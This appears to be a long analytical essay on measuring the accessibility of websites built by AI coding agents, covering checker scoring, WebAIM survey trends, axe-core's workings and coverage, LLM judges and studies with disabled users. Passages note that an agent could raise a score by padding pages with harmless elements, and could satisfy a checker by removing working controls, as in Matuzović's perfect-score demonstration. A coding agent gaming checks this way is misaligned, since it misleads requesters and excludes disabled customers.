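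The measures also disagree about which faults matter. The following table applies each of them to four versions of the pottery shop's page, assuming that the page has 500 elements and that the checkers cover 40 criteria:

| Version of the page | Huq and colleagues' score (higher is better) | AIMAC debt (lower is better) | Microsoft's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected faults | 100 | 0 | Pass |
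| "Buy" button has no accessible name | 98.65 | 5.0 | Fail |
| 60 captions in pale grey | 92.75 | 5.9 | Fail |
| Both faults | 91.4 | 10.9 | Fail |

The page with the nameless button scores 98.65, higher than any of the 90 real sites, although a blind customer may be unable to buy a mug there. The page with pale captions, which would not hinder her, scores six points lower. AIMAC scores the two pages more similarly because it gives more weight to a missing name and less to repeated contrast faults. Microsoft's test fails both pages, so an agent would get no reward for fixing only 59 of the 60 captions.

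An agent can also raise the score without fixing anything. If it adds 500 harmless elements to the page with the pale captions, the share of faulty elements halves and the score rises from 92.75 to 95.75. WebAIM warns of the same problem with its own data and prefers to count errors per page, but that count tends to be higher on longer pages because they have more places for errors.

### Do models do worse than people?

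Published comparisons disagree on whether models or people write more accessible code. According to Huq and colleagues, earlier studies found that models did slightly better. In one comparison, two older models rebuilt ten real web projects. This design is sensible because each generated site has the same purpose as its human counterpart. But a copy may lack the advertisements, cookie banners and old features that the original has accumulated, so there are fewer places for accessibility errors to occur.

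kc, who created a benchmark called WebAccessBench, reports the reverse. By kc's account, models produce over 50% more barriers than the average person did over the past seven years, even on an extremely optimistic measure. The human figure probably comes from WebAIM's yearly surveys, which began in 2019. kc's announcement does not specify how many pages the models built, or whether the 50% refers to barriers per page or per element.

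The choice of unit alone could reverse the answer:

| Test | What counts as one unit | Detected faults per unit | Units with no detected fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAIM, 2026 | One popular home page | 56.1 errors | 4.1% |
| AIMAC | One generated page | About 14 violations | Not given |
| Huq and colleagues | A whole generated site, in several states | 80.4 faulty elements | 0% |
| Microsoft | One generated component or page | 1.5 to 10 failures, depending on the model | 12% |

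AIMAC's generated pages have about a quarter as many faults as WebAIM's home pages, while Huq and colleagues' sites have over 40% more than WebAIM's. These counts are not directly comparable, because AIMAC's pages are single files without third-party advertising, Huq and colleagues examined several states of each site with three checkers, and WebAIM uses a different checker, WAVE.

Error rates per element are also hard to compare. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, 4.1% of page elements had a detected error, compared with roughly 14% of interface elements on Huq and colleagues' sites. WebAIM counts every element in the HTML, including invisible boxes used for layout. If Huq and colleagues left those boxes out, that explains part of the difference.

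I would not conclude from this that models are generally better or worse than people. A single generated page probably has fewer detectable faults than a popular home page, largely because it is simpler. To compare them fairly, a researcher could give human developers and coding agents the same request, then run the same scripts and checkers on the sites they build.

A requester also cares how the agent compares with what she would otherwise have used, which may be a shop platform or site builder rather than a programmer. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, home pages built with Shopify averaged 69.6 accessibility errors and those built with WooCommerce, another shop platform, averaged 75.6. Pages built with Webflow, a general site builder, averaged 28.4. An agent could therefore make a small shop's site more or less accessible, depending on which platform it replaces.

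### Did AI make the web less accessible in 2026?

*Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that WebAIM's 2026 survey found detectable WCAG failures on 95.9% of home pages, up from 94.8% in 2025. The share of pages with low-contrast text rose from 79.1% to 83.9%. WebAIM suggested that the changes probably reflect greater reliance on outside frameworks and libraries and on automated or AI-assisted coding. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey doesn't record who or what wrote each page.

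The rise is also less unusual than it may seem. It undid one year's improvement in the failure rate, which Ott, in *this still not for everyone*, gives as 98.1% in 2020, 96.3% in 2023 and 95.9% in 2024. These figures contradict the claim by Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, that the rise wiped out six years of slow progress. Errors per page rose by about 10% from 2025 to 2026, less than the 13.6% rise WebAIM measured between 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

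The average home page also grew by 14%, from 1,257 elements in WebAIM's 2025 survey to 1,437 in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* by Cutmore, so errors per element fell slightly. AI may have contributed to the growth by making it easy to add code, but home pages had been growing for years.

The error counts are evidence against the idea that badly written ARIA from coding tools caused most of the increase in errors. McSaveney points to ARIA as a sign of AI's influence because coding tools add it generously and its use rose by 27% in a year. But the average number of errors rose only from 57 to 59 on pages with ARIA, compared with 27 to 42 on pages without it. Pages without ARIA account for more than half of the overall rise, even though they are a minority. Pages may have moved from one group to the other between surveys, so these figures don't rule out AI as a cause.

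AI may also let more faults reach the public if it speeds up development more than testing. A Level Access survey of 2,530 digital professionals, which McSaveney also describes, offers some evidence for this. Of the respondents who used AI, 51% said it had sped up development, but only 30% said it had sped up testing. These are the respondents' impressions, and Level Access sells accessibility testing tools, so it benefits from the conclusion that testing needs more attention.

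WebAIM's survey could also miss harm that AI is causing, because it covers the home pages of popular websites. A potter's new online shop is unlikely to be among them. Sites that people build with an agent and publish without review could be getting much worse without affecting the survey's average.

A better test would follow individual sites over time. Huq and colleagues found their 748 AI-assisted websites through traces that agents leave in the code's history, such as signed commits and instruction files. For sites that predate the agent's first commit, a researcher could rebuild the versions from before and after that commit, run the same checkers on both, and compare the change with the change in similar projects without such traces. Some developers remove the traces, so the comparison group would contain some AI-written code, which would make any effect look smaller than it is.

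## What do automated accessibility checkers detect, and what do they miss?

Most of the error counts for agent-built websites come from automated checkers, programs that apply fixed rules to a page. A checker can measure the contrast of 500 captions in seconds, but it may pass a page on which a blind customer cannot buy anything. The usefulness of a score of 88 or a pass rate of 12% depends on which faults the rules can detect.

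### From a page to a list of errors

Several of the studies so far used axe-core, a free checker from the company Deque. Its documentation, *Axe Javascript Accessibility API* and *Axe Developer Guide*, describes how a scan works:

1. A browser loads the page, runs its scripts and applies its styles. axe-core runs inside that browser, reads the tree of elements that make up the page and works out the role and accessible name of each.
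2. Each rule has a selector that picks out the elements to test, such as all images or all buttons. If the page has none, the rule is "inapplicable".
3. The rule runs one or more small checks on each element, and each check returns true, false or undefined. Some rules need only one check to succeed, since a button can get its name from its text or from an ARIA label. Others need every check to succeed.
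4. axe-core sorts the results into passes, violations and "incomplete" results, which a person has to review.
5. Each violation gets a severity: minor, moderate, serious or critical. If several checks fail, the most severe one counts.

Because of the second step, a change that makes a page less accessible can remove a violation from the report. Suppose the potter's "Buy" control shows only a basket icon, drawn with CSS, and has no text. If it is a native button, the rule for button names selects it, finds no name and reports a critical violation. If it is a clickable div with no role, which is less accessible, that rule never selects it and so reports no violation.

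axe-core also skips anything hidden at the time of the scan, such as a closed menu or dialog. The documentation advises testers to open each hidden part and run the scan again, much as Huq and colleagues did when they scanned their 90 sites at several points during use.

### How a checker measures contrast

Contrast faults make up most of what checkers report on agent-built pages, and the rule for them is pure arithmetic. WCAG gives every colour a relative luminance L, from 0 for black to 1 for white:

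```
c        = colour value / 255              (for red, green and blue)
linear c = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4       (very dark values: c / 12.92)
L        = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue   (linear values)

contrast = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)       (L1 is the lighter colour)
```

At level AA, ordinary text needs a contrast of at least 4.5 and large text at least 3. White has a luminance of 1, so the top of the fraction is 1.05 for any text on a white background. Two neighbouring greys then come out on opposite sides of the limit:

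| Text colour on white | Value of each channel | L | Contrast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #777777 | 119 | 0.1845 | 1.05 / 0.2345 = 4.48 | Fail |
| #767676 | 118 | 0.1812 | 1.05 / 0.2312 = 4.54 | Pass |

Hardly any customer could tell these greys apart, but the checker reports 60 violations if the potter's 60 captions are in the first grey and none if they are in the second. Any fixed limit will separate some nearly identical colours, and this one gives the same result every time, which a panel of raters would not. But a page's error count can change a lot without any change for the people reading it.

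The formula also requires both the text colour and the background colour. If white text lies across a photograph of a mug, the background differs from letter to letter, and axe-core usually returns "incomplete". A study that counts only violations then treats the text as if it had passed.

### Why checkers disagree

Two accessibility checkers can rank the same websites in opposite order. *Accessibility Metatesting* (Pool, 2023) describes a comparison of checkers that included a Dutch and a German website. Mauve found 12 errors on the Dutch site and 16 on the German one, while another tool found 104 on the Dutch site and 1 on the German one.

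This is partly because each checker covers a different set of WCAG criteria. Pool also describes a study in which five tools together reported 11 issues, and at least three of the tools were needed to find them all. Checkers may also analyse different versions of the page. Some older ones analyse the HTML file as the server sends it, before any scripts have run. On a modern site, scripts may create most of the buttons, so these checkers would not test them.

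The third reason is that some checkers are designed to report fewer doubtful cases. Wilco Fiers, who helped lead a W3C group on testing rules, explained why in a comment on *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017), a blog post from the UK Government Digital Service. A checker that runs automatically, without an expert reviewing the results, should avoid false alarms, so it will miss more real faults. axe-core is this kind of checker. A tool for experts can report more doubtful cases because they can dismiss the wrong ones.

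*Beyond Checklist Compliance* (2026), a study of websites in Bangladesh, used several checkers for this reason. Combining tools finds more faults but makes the totals harder to compare with those of a study that used only one.

### One checker, three coverage figures

People often quote a single percentage for how much of accessibility a checker covers. For axe-core alone there are at least three:

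| Source | axe-core's share | What the share is out of |
|---|---|---|
| Deque, by criterion | 32% | 50 WCAG criteria at levels A and AA |
| UK Government Digital Service, 2018 | 29% | 142 barriers planted on test pages |
| Deque, by issue | 57% | 294,958 issues on real pages |

The British figure comes from an audit in which the Government Digital Service built what it called the world's least accessible web page, with barriers ranging from images without descriptions to flashing content without a warning. In the first round, in 2017, ten tools together missed 42 of 143 barriers, or 29%, including links marked only by colour and long passages in italics. By April 2018 the audit covered 13 tools, and *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* gives their individual scores, which range from 13% to 40% of the barriers detected. FAE's score rose from 28% to 50% when the audit also counted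 items that the tool flagged for a person to check. axe-core flags few such items, and its score rose only from 29% to 30%.

A page with planted faults can make a tool look worse or better than it would on real sites. It gives a rare fault as much weight as a common one, which makes a tool that is good at common faults look worse. But Steve Green, another commenter on the blog post, pointed out that the page lacked the faults he considered most serious in practice, which were scripted replacements for native form controls (the potter's div is one). It also had no date pickers or carousels. He wrote that tools handle these badly, so the results looked better than his experience suggested.

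Deque's figures come from more than 2,000 first-time audits, in which its staff tested over 13,000 pages and page states with axe-core and by hand. Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* argues that the share of issues is the better measure, because developers have to fix issues one by one. It openly sets out to disprove the common belief that automated tests cover only 20 to 30% of the work. Deque sells testing tools, and faults that its own auditors overlooked are missing from the total, which would make the 57% too high. On the other hand, Deque published the counts for every criterion, so readers can see where the 57% comes from:

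| WCAG criterion | Issues in the audits | Share axe-core found |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast (Minimum) | 88,714 | 83% |
| Name, Role, Value | 48,287 | 54% |
| Info and Relationships | 36,382 | 45% |
| Parsing | 34,488 | 90% |
| Focus Order | 9,553 | 0% |
| Keyboard | 9,412 | 2.5% |
| Focus Visible | 7,312 | 0% |
| Label in Name | 527 | 6% |

Contrast alone accounts for 30% of the issues and for well over 40% of those that axe-core found. W3C removed the parsing criterion, which concerned malformed HTML, from WCAG in version 2.2. Excluding parsing issues lowers the share of issues that axe-core found from 57% to 53%, and excluding contrast issues as well lowers it to 37%. Deque's *axe-core* page still gives 57% as the average.

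The average is almost meaningless for a customer who uses only a keyboard. Deque's audits contain 26,277 issues with keyboard operation, focus order and visible focus, and axe-core found fewer than 1% of them. Huq and colleagues' checkers found keyboard failures on 22 agent-built sites, which is therefore probably an undercount. They ran two other checkers besides axe-core, and those may have found more, but inspecting a page without pressing any keys gives little evidence of whether it works with a keyboard.

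### How often is a reported error real?

Coverage doesn't measure false alarms. A checker could find every fault on a page and also report hundreds that don't exist. Vigo, Brown and Conway studied this in 2013 by comparing the results of several tools with the judgments of four experts, one of them a blind user of assistive technology. According to *Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools Only Produce a 60-70% Correctness*, a blog post by a colleague of Vigo's, results from some of the most common tools were only 60 to 70% correct.

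That figure is old, and in *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*, Groves, an accessibility consultant who has built checkers himself, disputes how the researchers arrived at it. He objects that about half of the tools did not test the page as the browser renders it, and that the researchers did not give the tools' versions or settings. His most interesting objection is that the experts had no fixed procedure and some of them used automated tools. The researchers conceded that the experts could make mistakes, so some of the "errors" attributed to the checkers may have been the experts' own. Groves still considers the data useful evidence of how much tools differ from each other.

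A newer measurement has a similar problem. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026), axe-core classified 662 pages as faulty or clean, of which half were faulty and half were corrected versions of the same pages. It caught 93% of the faulty pages, but only 51% of the pages it flagged were in the faulty half, so it must also have flagged about nine in ten of the corrected pages.

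This may not be the true rate of false alarms, because Oyelayo and colleagues say that some violations may remain in the corrected pages. The rule that fired most often, that all content should be inside labelled regions of the page, is a Deque recommendation and not a WCAG requirement. The 93% is no more informative, because the faulty pages came from a collection that other researchers had assembled largely with axe-core. There appears to be no recent measurement of axe-core's false alarms against a trustworthy standard.

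### An unusable page with a perfect score

Lighthouse, the testing tool built into the Chrome browser, runs a subset of axe-core's rules. In 2019, web developer Manuel Matuzović made a page as inaccessible as he could while keeping a Lighthouse score of 100. He later demonstrated this in a talk, *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, published on the video site Conffab.

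He began with a good page that had a heading, a link, two paragraphs and a short form. Then he excluded one group of users after another.

- **Screen-reader users.** He put the content in a container marked `aria-hidden="true"`, which removes it from the accessibility tree. The score fell to 95, because hidden content must not contain controls that the keyboard can reach. So he replaced the button with a div, the text field with an editable div and the link with text that a script made clickable. The score went back to 100.
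- **Keyboard users.** He removed the outline that marks the current control, and added a script that cancelled every key press. The score stayed at 100.
- **Mouse users.** He hid the cursor and disabled clicking. The score stayed at 100.
- **People who use Windows' high-contrast mode.** He gave the text the same colour as the background, again without losing a point.
- **Everyone else.** He made the page 97% transparent, and the score fell to 94 for low contrast. He then achieved the same transparency with a different CSS property, `filter`, which the contrast rule did not take into account, and the score returned to 100.

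If the text was black on white, the last step left it with a contrast ratio of about 1.07, close to the minimum of 1. The full axe-core extension reported one error, the lack of a way to skip repeated content. Matuzović added a skip link that led nowhere, and the error disappeared. WAVE, WebAIM's checker, detected that the link was broken, so he made it point to itself. All three tools then reported no errors, although nobody could use the page.

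Matuzović reported the transparency gap to axe-core's developers, and they may have closed others since. He didn't blame the tools, which he uses almost every day. No ordinary developer would build this page, so it is weak evidence of how often perfect scores mislead. But the first step should worry anyone who uses a checker to guide repairs. Lighthouse correctly detected a conflict between hidden content and working controls, and Matuzović resolved it by removing the working controls. A person or coding agent trying only to raise the score could do the same without intending to exclude anyone.

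### Attributes that are present but meaningless

A fault can also survive a scan without any tricks. Fathallah, Hernández and Staab (2025), in *AccessGuru*, divide accessibility violations into three categories, which look like this in the pottery shop:

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Required code is missing or malformed | The photo of a mug has no text alternative |
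| Layout | The visual arrangement creates a barrier | The price is in pale grey |
| Semantic | The required code is there but conveys nothing useful | The photo's text alternative is "image" |

Rule-based checkers are suited to the first two categories. In the third, the rule checks only whether a text alternative exists, so "image" passes even though it tells a blind customer nothing about the mug. But a fault's category doesn't determine whether a checker will detect it. The potter's div has a syntactic fault, a missing role, that axe-core doesn't report.

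Fathallah and colleagues used GPT-4o to find semantic faults, giving it a page's HTML, a screenshot and a list of possible faults. On 16 real pages, axe-core found 97 syntactic and layout violations, and GPT-4o reported 104 semantic ones. If all 201 are real faults, axe-core missed more than half of them.

*Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs* (Calò, Gurita and De Russis, 2026) examined how common such faults are on 300 pages generated by three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o). The same models then acted as judges and looked for six kinds of fault, including headings that did not match the text below them. The paper reports 541 violations, or nearly two per page. Generic button labels, such as "Submit", and vague links, such as "Read more", each made up about a quarter of the violations.

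The total of 541 is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The bars in its chart of violations by type sum to 1,086, about twice that total. Another chart gives averages of 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8 violations per page for the three generating models, which would make 360 in total if each model wrote 100 pages. The judges may have reported the same fault more than once, with some charts counting duplicates and others not, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Semantic faults are probably still common on these pages, but the exact rate is unreliable.

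### What LLM judges add, and where they fail

To test the judges, Calò and colleagues made 721 altered copies of the generated pages, each with one planted fault, such as a form label changed to "Field 1". Gemini found 92% of the planted faults, Claude 84% and GPT-4o 80%. Meaningless text alternatives were the easiest to find, at 95% on average. Mismatched headings were the hardest, at 68%, and GPT-4o caught only half of them. The models improve on axe-core, which is not designed to find any of these faults. They date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better.

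However, the paper doesn't report how often the judges flagged elements that were fine, and a judge that flagged every element would find all 721 faults. Planted faults are also more obvious than natural ones. The judges received the HTML without a picture of the page, so they could recognise "image" as a bad description but could not detect that "blue mug" was wrong for a red one. Giving the judge a screenshot, as Fathallah and colleagues did, should help with this, but a screenshot doesn't show where a link leads. Their model also sometimes reported violations that didn't exist or flagged the wrong element. They could automatically discard findings that quoted code not on the page, but they had to check the rest by hand.

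For faults that a rule can detect, a rule-based checker is cheaper to run and more consistent than an LLM judge, which may add more noise than information. When Oyelayo and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2.5 on their 662 pages, it reported syntactic faults on 91% of them, against 45% for axe-core. Fewer than half of the model's reports matched axe-core's, although some of the others may have been real faults that axe-core missed. The model also did poorly on layout, but the researchers had removed the pages' embedded styles to help it focus, and it can't calculate contrast without the colours.

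Deciding what counts as a semantic fault is harder. Calò and colleagues had four experts trained in web accessibility judge 324 elements from nine pages. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.24. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two experts each marked a fifth of the elements as faulty, they would agree on 68% of the elements by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on about 76%.

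The LLM judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Measured against the record of planted faults, the judges reached a kappa of 0.69 to 0.94, while the experts averaged 0.23. The planted faults followed simple patterns that a model can easily match, and the experts may have judged whether the label was good enough in its setting, so these scores don't show that the models understand accessibility better than trained people.

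Many of the experts' disagreements were of that kind. They differed on whether "Submit" is acceptable on a page with a single form, and on whether "company logo" describes a logo well enough. A more capable judge would not resolve these cases, because the answer depends on what someone who hears the label already knows about the page. Calò and colleagues recommend asking people who use assistive technology.

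## Does a page that passes the checkers work for disabled people?

Whether "Submit" is a good enough label depends on the customer who hears it, so researchers have to watch disabled people use web pages. They were doing this long before coding agents existed, and their results separate three standards that are easy to confuse: a checker detects no violations on the page, an expert who reads the code and tries the page judges that it conforms to WCAG, and disabled people can do what they came for without undue effort.

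The pottery shop can meet one standard and fail the next:

- **No detected violations, but no conformance.** If a customer leaves the postcode blank, the order form turns the field's border red and does nothing else. Every field has a name and all the text has enough contrast, so a checker finds no fault. An expert would fail the page on criterion 3.3.1, "Error Identification", which requires a description of the error in text.
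- **Conformance, but no sale.** The potter fixes the form. Her delivery charges are at the end of a page called "Our story", which has proper headings and a clearly named link. An expert finds no violation. A blind customer opens "Delivery", hears no prices, listens to two more pages and gives up.

A page can also fail the first two standards and still work for a particular customer. For example, the shop with pale captions works for a blind customer.

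Checkers and experts also disagree about pages that models write. Guriţă and Vatavu (2025), in *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers*, had two models write 40 home pages for a banking app, half of them from a request that listed accessibility requirements. A checker found similar numbers of failures in both halves, but two experts found that the requirements had helped. The checker covered 50 criteria, while the experts considered only ten, several of which matched the requirements in the request, so the experts were more likely to notice the improvement. Abu Doush and Kassem (2025), in *Can generative AI create accessible web code*, tested components such as login forms by hand with a keyboard and screen reader. All four models could write semantically valid code, but the components often failed to comply fully, even though the prompts included accessibility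 requirements.

### Fifty disabled people and a hundred websites

*The Web* (2004) reports an investigation by the Disability Rights Commission, then a British public body. Researchers at City University London ran a checker on 1,000 home pages, then asked 50 disabled people to try 100 of the sites. Each person was given two tasks on each of ten sites. Together they attempted 913 tasks, mostly at home with their own equipment. People at home could not always tell whether they had succeeded, so the success rates include only the 769 tasks whose outcome was reasonably certain.

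| Group | Tasks completed | Ease of tasks (7 = very easy) | Most frequent problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 53% | 4.2 | Page incompatible with the screen reader |
| Partially sighted | 76% | 5.1 | Poor colours and contrast |
| Dyslexic | 83% | 5.6 | Unclear page layout |
| Deaf or hard of hearing | 85% | 5.8 | Unclear page layout |
| Physically disabled | 85% | 6.8 | Confusing navigation |

The overall success rate was 76%, but blind people failed almost half of their tasks. The other groups' figures may also overstate how well the sites worked for them. For example, the investigation did not address the needs of people who prefer British Sign Language or simplified "Easy Read" text, so it provides little evidence of whether they could understand the sites.

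The researchers then ran the checker on up to 500 pages of each site, nearly 39,000 pages in all, and found that the results did not predict how people had fared. One reason may be that nearly all the sites were poor, which left few good ones to compare with the bad. Of the 1,000 home pages, 81% failed even the most basic level of WCAG 1.0, the version in use at the time.

Another reason is that people ran into many problems that a checker could not find. Participants and observers identified 585 problems, and 55% of them related to a WCAG checkpoint, the equivalent of today's success criterion. Experts who inspected 20 of the sites estimated that 38% of all problems related to a checkpoint but would have needed a manual check. That leaves about 17% that the checker could have found automatically.

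Today's checkers are better, and Deque reports that axe-core finds 57% of the issues in its audits. But auditors look for violations of a standard, so they don't count problems outside it, such as delivery charges in an odd place. Much of the difference between 17% and 57% may come from what the researchers counted.

### How much of the trouble does WCAG cover?

WCAG 2.0 replaced the first version in 2008. *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the new version covered more of the problems users encounter. Thirty-two blind people used 16 websites, with ten people on each site. They thought aloud as they did tasks such as booking concert tickets, and paused to rate the severity of each problem. The researchers recorded 1,383 problems and looked for a WCAG criterion that clearly addressed each one. *Disabled people and the Web* (Freire, 2012)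 adds 19 partially sighted and 13 dyslexic people who used the same sites.

| Study | Participants | Problems that WCAG 1.0 covered | Problems that WCAG 2.0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability Rights Commission | 50 people in five groups | 55% | Not yet published |
| Power and colleagues | 32 blind people | 43% | 50% |
| Freire | 19 partially sighted people | 24% | 34% |
| Freire | 13 dyslexic people | 7% | 16% |

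WCAG has gained criteria since 2012, so its coverage is probably somewhat higher now.

For 42% of the problems that blind participants had, the site had not met a relevant WCAG 2.0 criterion. Meeting it might have prevented the problem, but the study could not test this.

For another 8%, the site met the criterion but the person still had the problem. Participants complained 117 times that they could not tell where a link led, and in 41 of those cases the link satisfied the criterion on link purpose. Some videos came with a written description of what was on the screen, which is enough for level A, but blind participants wanted a spoken one.

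The remaining half of the problems had no clearly relevant criterion. The two most common types were missing information that people expected to find on a page (88 cases) and information that appeared where they did not expect it (99 cases). People also met slow pages, broken links and long passages they had to get through to reach what they needed. WCAG has a criterion about skipping blocks that recur on every page, such as menus, but it does not cover a long introduction that appears only once.

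Not everyone accepts that these are accessibility problems. In *Guidelines are only half of the story* (2012), a discussion on WebAIM's mailing list, Andrew Kirkpatrick agreed that they were real problems for users but doubted that an accessibility standard needed to cover them. W3C's *Statement on Web Access Report from UK Disability Rights Commission* (2004) had similarly distinguished barriers specific to disabled people from usability problems that affect everyone. W3C also said its guidelines covered 95% of the British findings, but it counted only the most frequent types of problem, which make up 425 of the 585, and 18 of the 95 percentage points came from separate guidelines for browsers and media players. A browser may well be at fault, but the potter cannot fix it, and her customer still cannot use the page.

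Power and colleagues reply that earlier research found blind people rate the problems they share with sighted people as more severe than sighted people do, and that WCAG already covers some usability issues, such as help with errors. The first reply is more persuasive, because a sighted customer who opens the wrong page can see that within seconds, while a screen-reader user may have to listen to much of the page to find out. A coding agent that met every criterion in WCAG 2.0 would still have left half of these blind participants' problems unaddressed, although standards writers have good reasons to exclude what they cannot test precisely.

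Freire's results also show why one disabled group cannot stand in for another. The participants reported 1,513 distinct problems, and over 83% affected only one of the three groups. Only blind people reported that headings were missing. Dyslexic people reported a lack of features such as search boxes and automatic completion of words they could not spell. Seven of the 13 dyslexic participants had trouble with black text on a white background, which gave some of them headaches. Black on white has a contrast of 21 to 1, the highest the contrast formula can give.

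### Do people do better on sites that conform?

WCAG could cover only half the problems and still make a large difference. The Disability Rights Commission's researchers tested this by giving blind people and a matched group of non-disabled people tasks on three sites with high accessibility ratings and three with low ones:

| Sites | Blind: tasks completed | Blind: average time | Non-disabled: tasks completed | Non-disabled: average time |
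|---|---|---|---|---|
| High accessibility | Nearly all | 114 seconds | Nearly all | 36 seconds |
| Low accessibility | 67% | 173 seconds | All | 52 seconds |

This is evidence that accessible design can determine whether a blind person finishes a task. But non-disabled people were also slower on the low-accessibility sites, by almost as large a proportion. Accessible design may help everyone, as the researchers concluded, or those three sites may have been more complicated.

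Power and colleagues found that conformance to WCAG 2.0 made no significant difference to the number of problems blind people met, but this is weaker evidence against the standard than it seems. Freire's thesis reports an average of 5.79 problems per person on conforming sites and 9.42 on the others, with a p-value of 0.28. Three of the sites counted as conforming had each missed the standard by a single fault, and the paper and the thesis differ on which three. The published averages match the paper's list, with the ticket seller Ticketmaster left out as an outlier. Repeating the test on those 15 sites with the thesis's figures gives a p-value of about 0.05. Fifteen sites are too few to show whether conformance reduces problems, and the sites with the most problems, such as Ford's and the British Museum's, were probably also large and complicated.

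In the same data, blind people had more problems on sites that broke more kinds of criteria (a correlation of 0.54). The correlation with the total number of violations was weaker (0.41) and not significant. Huq and colleagues give breadth and prevalence equal weight in their accessibility score, and with so few sites, the two correlations are too close to show which should count more. Partially sighted and dyslexic people had about as many problems on conforming sites as on nonconforming ones.

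A fairer comparison uses two versions of the same site. Vollenwyder, Petralito and colleagues (2023), in *How compliance with web accessibility standards shapes the experiences of users*, built one version of an online shop to level AA and another with low conformance. They randomly assigned 66 people with visual impairments and 65 without to one of the two versions. Conformance had no statistically significant effect on usability or on the experience people reported. In their written answers, though, people with visual impairments described more positive experiences with the conforming shop.

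This result is a reason not to treat AA as proof that a shop works, but it doesn't show that conformance is useless. Most participants were experienced, and online shops are familiar. If half of the 66 participants with visual impairments used each version, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect among them, of about 0.7 standard deviations. Another randomised experiment, with three versions of a website, found that people with visual impairments and people without them performed better on the version that conformed most closely. The benefit probably depends on which faults a site has and whether they get in the way of the task. For example, an unnamed "Buy" button matters much more than an unnamed decorative picture.

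### Three blind testers on six agent-built sites

Huq and colleagues recruited three blind people to try some of their agent-built sites, through program-l, a mailing list for blind and visually impaired professionals. Each tester got the same six sites, two from each of three projects. The same combination of agent, model and effort setting built both sites in a pair, but one was a default site and the other was built with a Skill that covered how to audit a site for accessibility. A Skill is a file of instructions that a coding agent loads when a task matches its description.

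The testers worked through set tasks, such as creating a recipe, in 90-minute sessions. When a tester got stuck, the researchers waited before helping so that the tester could work out what was wrong and describe it. After each task, the researchers asked about any difficulties and counted the issues that the tester confirmed.

| Site | Faulty elements, default site | Criteria broken, default site | Issues per tester, default site | Issues per tester, with the Skill |
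|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4 | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 2 | 10, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 6 |
| Travel journal with charts | 25 | 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

The checkers found the most faulty elements on the travel journal, but the testers reported only seven issues there, the fewest of the three default sites. The planner had ten fewer faulty elements than the journal, yet the testers reported 22 issues on it. The number of criteria broken does not match the testers' experience either, since the catalogue broke the most criteria.

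Contrast probably explains much of this. All 90 default sites broke the contrast criterion, so it must be one of the two that the travel journal broke, and it may account for most of the 25 faulty elements. A screen reader reads pale grey text and black text aloud in the same way, so a blind tester has no way to notice the difference. All 30 planners also broke the criterion on names, roles and values, so the two criteria that the tested planner broke must be that one and contrast. Unnamed form fields would repeatedly hinder a blind tester entering a recipe. Testers also had more to do in the planner, and it may have been harder to use for reasons that no criterion covers.

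People with low vision are best placed to judge contrast, and none took part in the testing. The fact that the testers did not mention contrast is therefore not evidence that poor contrast is harmless.

With the Skill, the number of issues fell in five of the nine comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in one. The total fell from 38 to 32. If the Skill had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six changes would be improvements about 11% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence because the nine comparisons involve only three pairs of sites. Agents also produce different sites from the same request, so one of a pair might have been better by luck. The paper also doesn't report which version each tester tried first, which matters because people usually find a task easier the second time.

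The sites probably looked better than they would to most blind visitors, because the researchers picked them from the highest-scoring quarter and the testers came from a list for professionals, who may get around obstacles that would stop a less experienced person. The paper also counts issues without reporting their severity or how many tasks each tester completed, so the counts don't distinguish minor irritations from problems that kept a tester from finishing a task, such as saving a recipe.

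Three people can prove that a barrier exists, because one person who cannot get past it is enough. They cannot show that a site works. If all three finish a task, the true success rate among similar people could still be as low as 37%, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. They also miss a lot. If a problem affects one visitor in ten, the chance that at least one of three testers meets it is:

```
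1 − 0.9^3 = 0.27
```

Problems that affect only one tester seem to be common. In Freire's study, about ten blind people used each site. They met 771 distinct problems, and only 149 of these affected more than one person. Three testers picked at random from the ten would have missed roughly 70% of the problems that only one person met.

### What each kind of test can be trusted for

These limits are a good reason to use checkers. Huq and colleagues could scan 90 sites but had people try only six. Testing all 90 with three people at the same pace would have taken 45 sessions and $2,700 in gift cards. A research project could afford that once, but a programmer checking whether a change broke anything needs an answer in seconds.

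A checker also returns the same result no matter who scans the page, but users disagree about how severe a problem is. When two or more of Freire's blind participants met the same problem, all their ratings fell within one point of each other on a four-point severity scale only 54% of the time. The same fault may stop one person and only slow another down, so this disagreement isn't necessarily error.

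Many of the faults that checkers find are real barriers, including poor contrast and missing names, which are common on agent-built sites. In the Disability Rights Commission's study, poor colours and contrast were the most frequent complaint among partially sighted people, and wrong or missing labels were the second most frequent among blind people. A developer who fixed only what a checker reported would have solved some of these users' problems.

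Expert audits can cover keyboard use and whether a label makes sense, but experts often disagree about what counts as a problem. Power and colleagues describe a study in which 22 experts assessed pages against WCAG 2.0. On half of the criteria, the experts did not reach 80% agreement about whether a page had a problem. They missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false.

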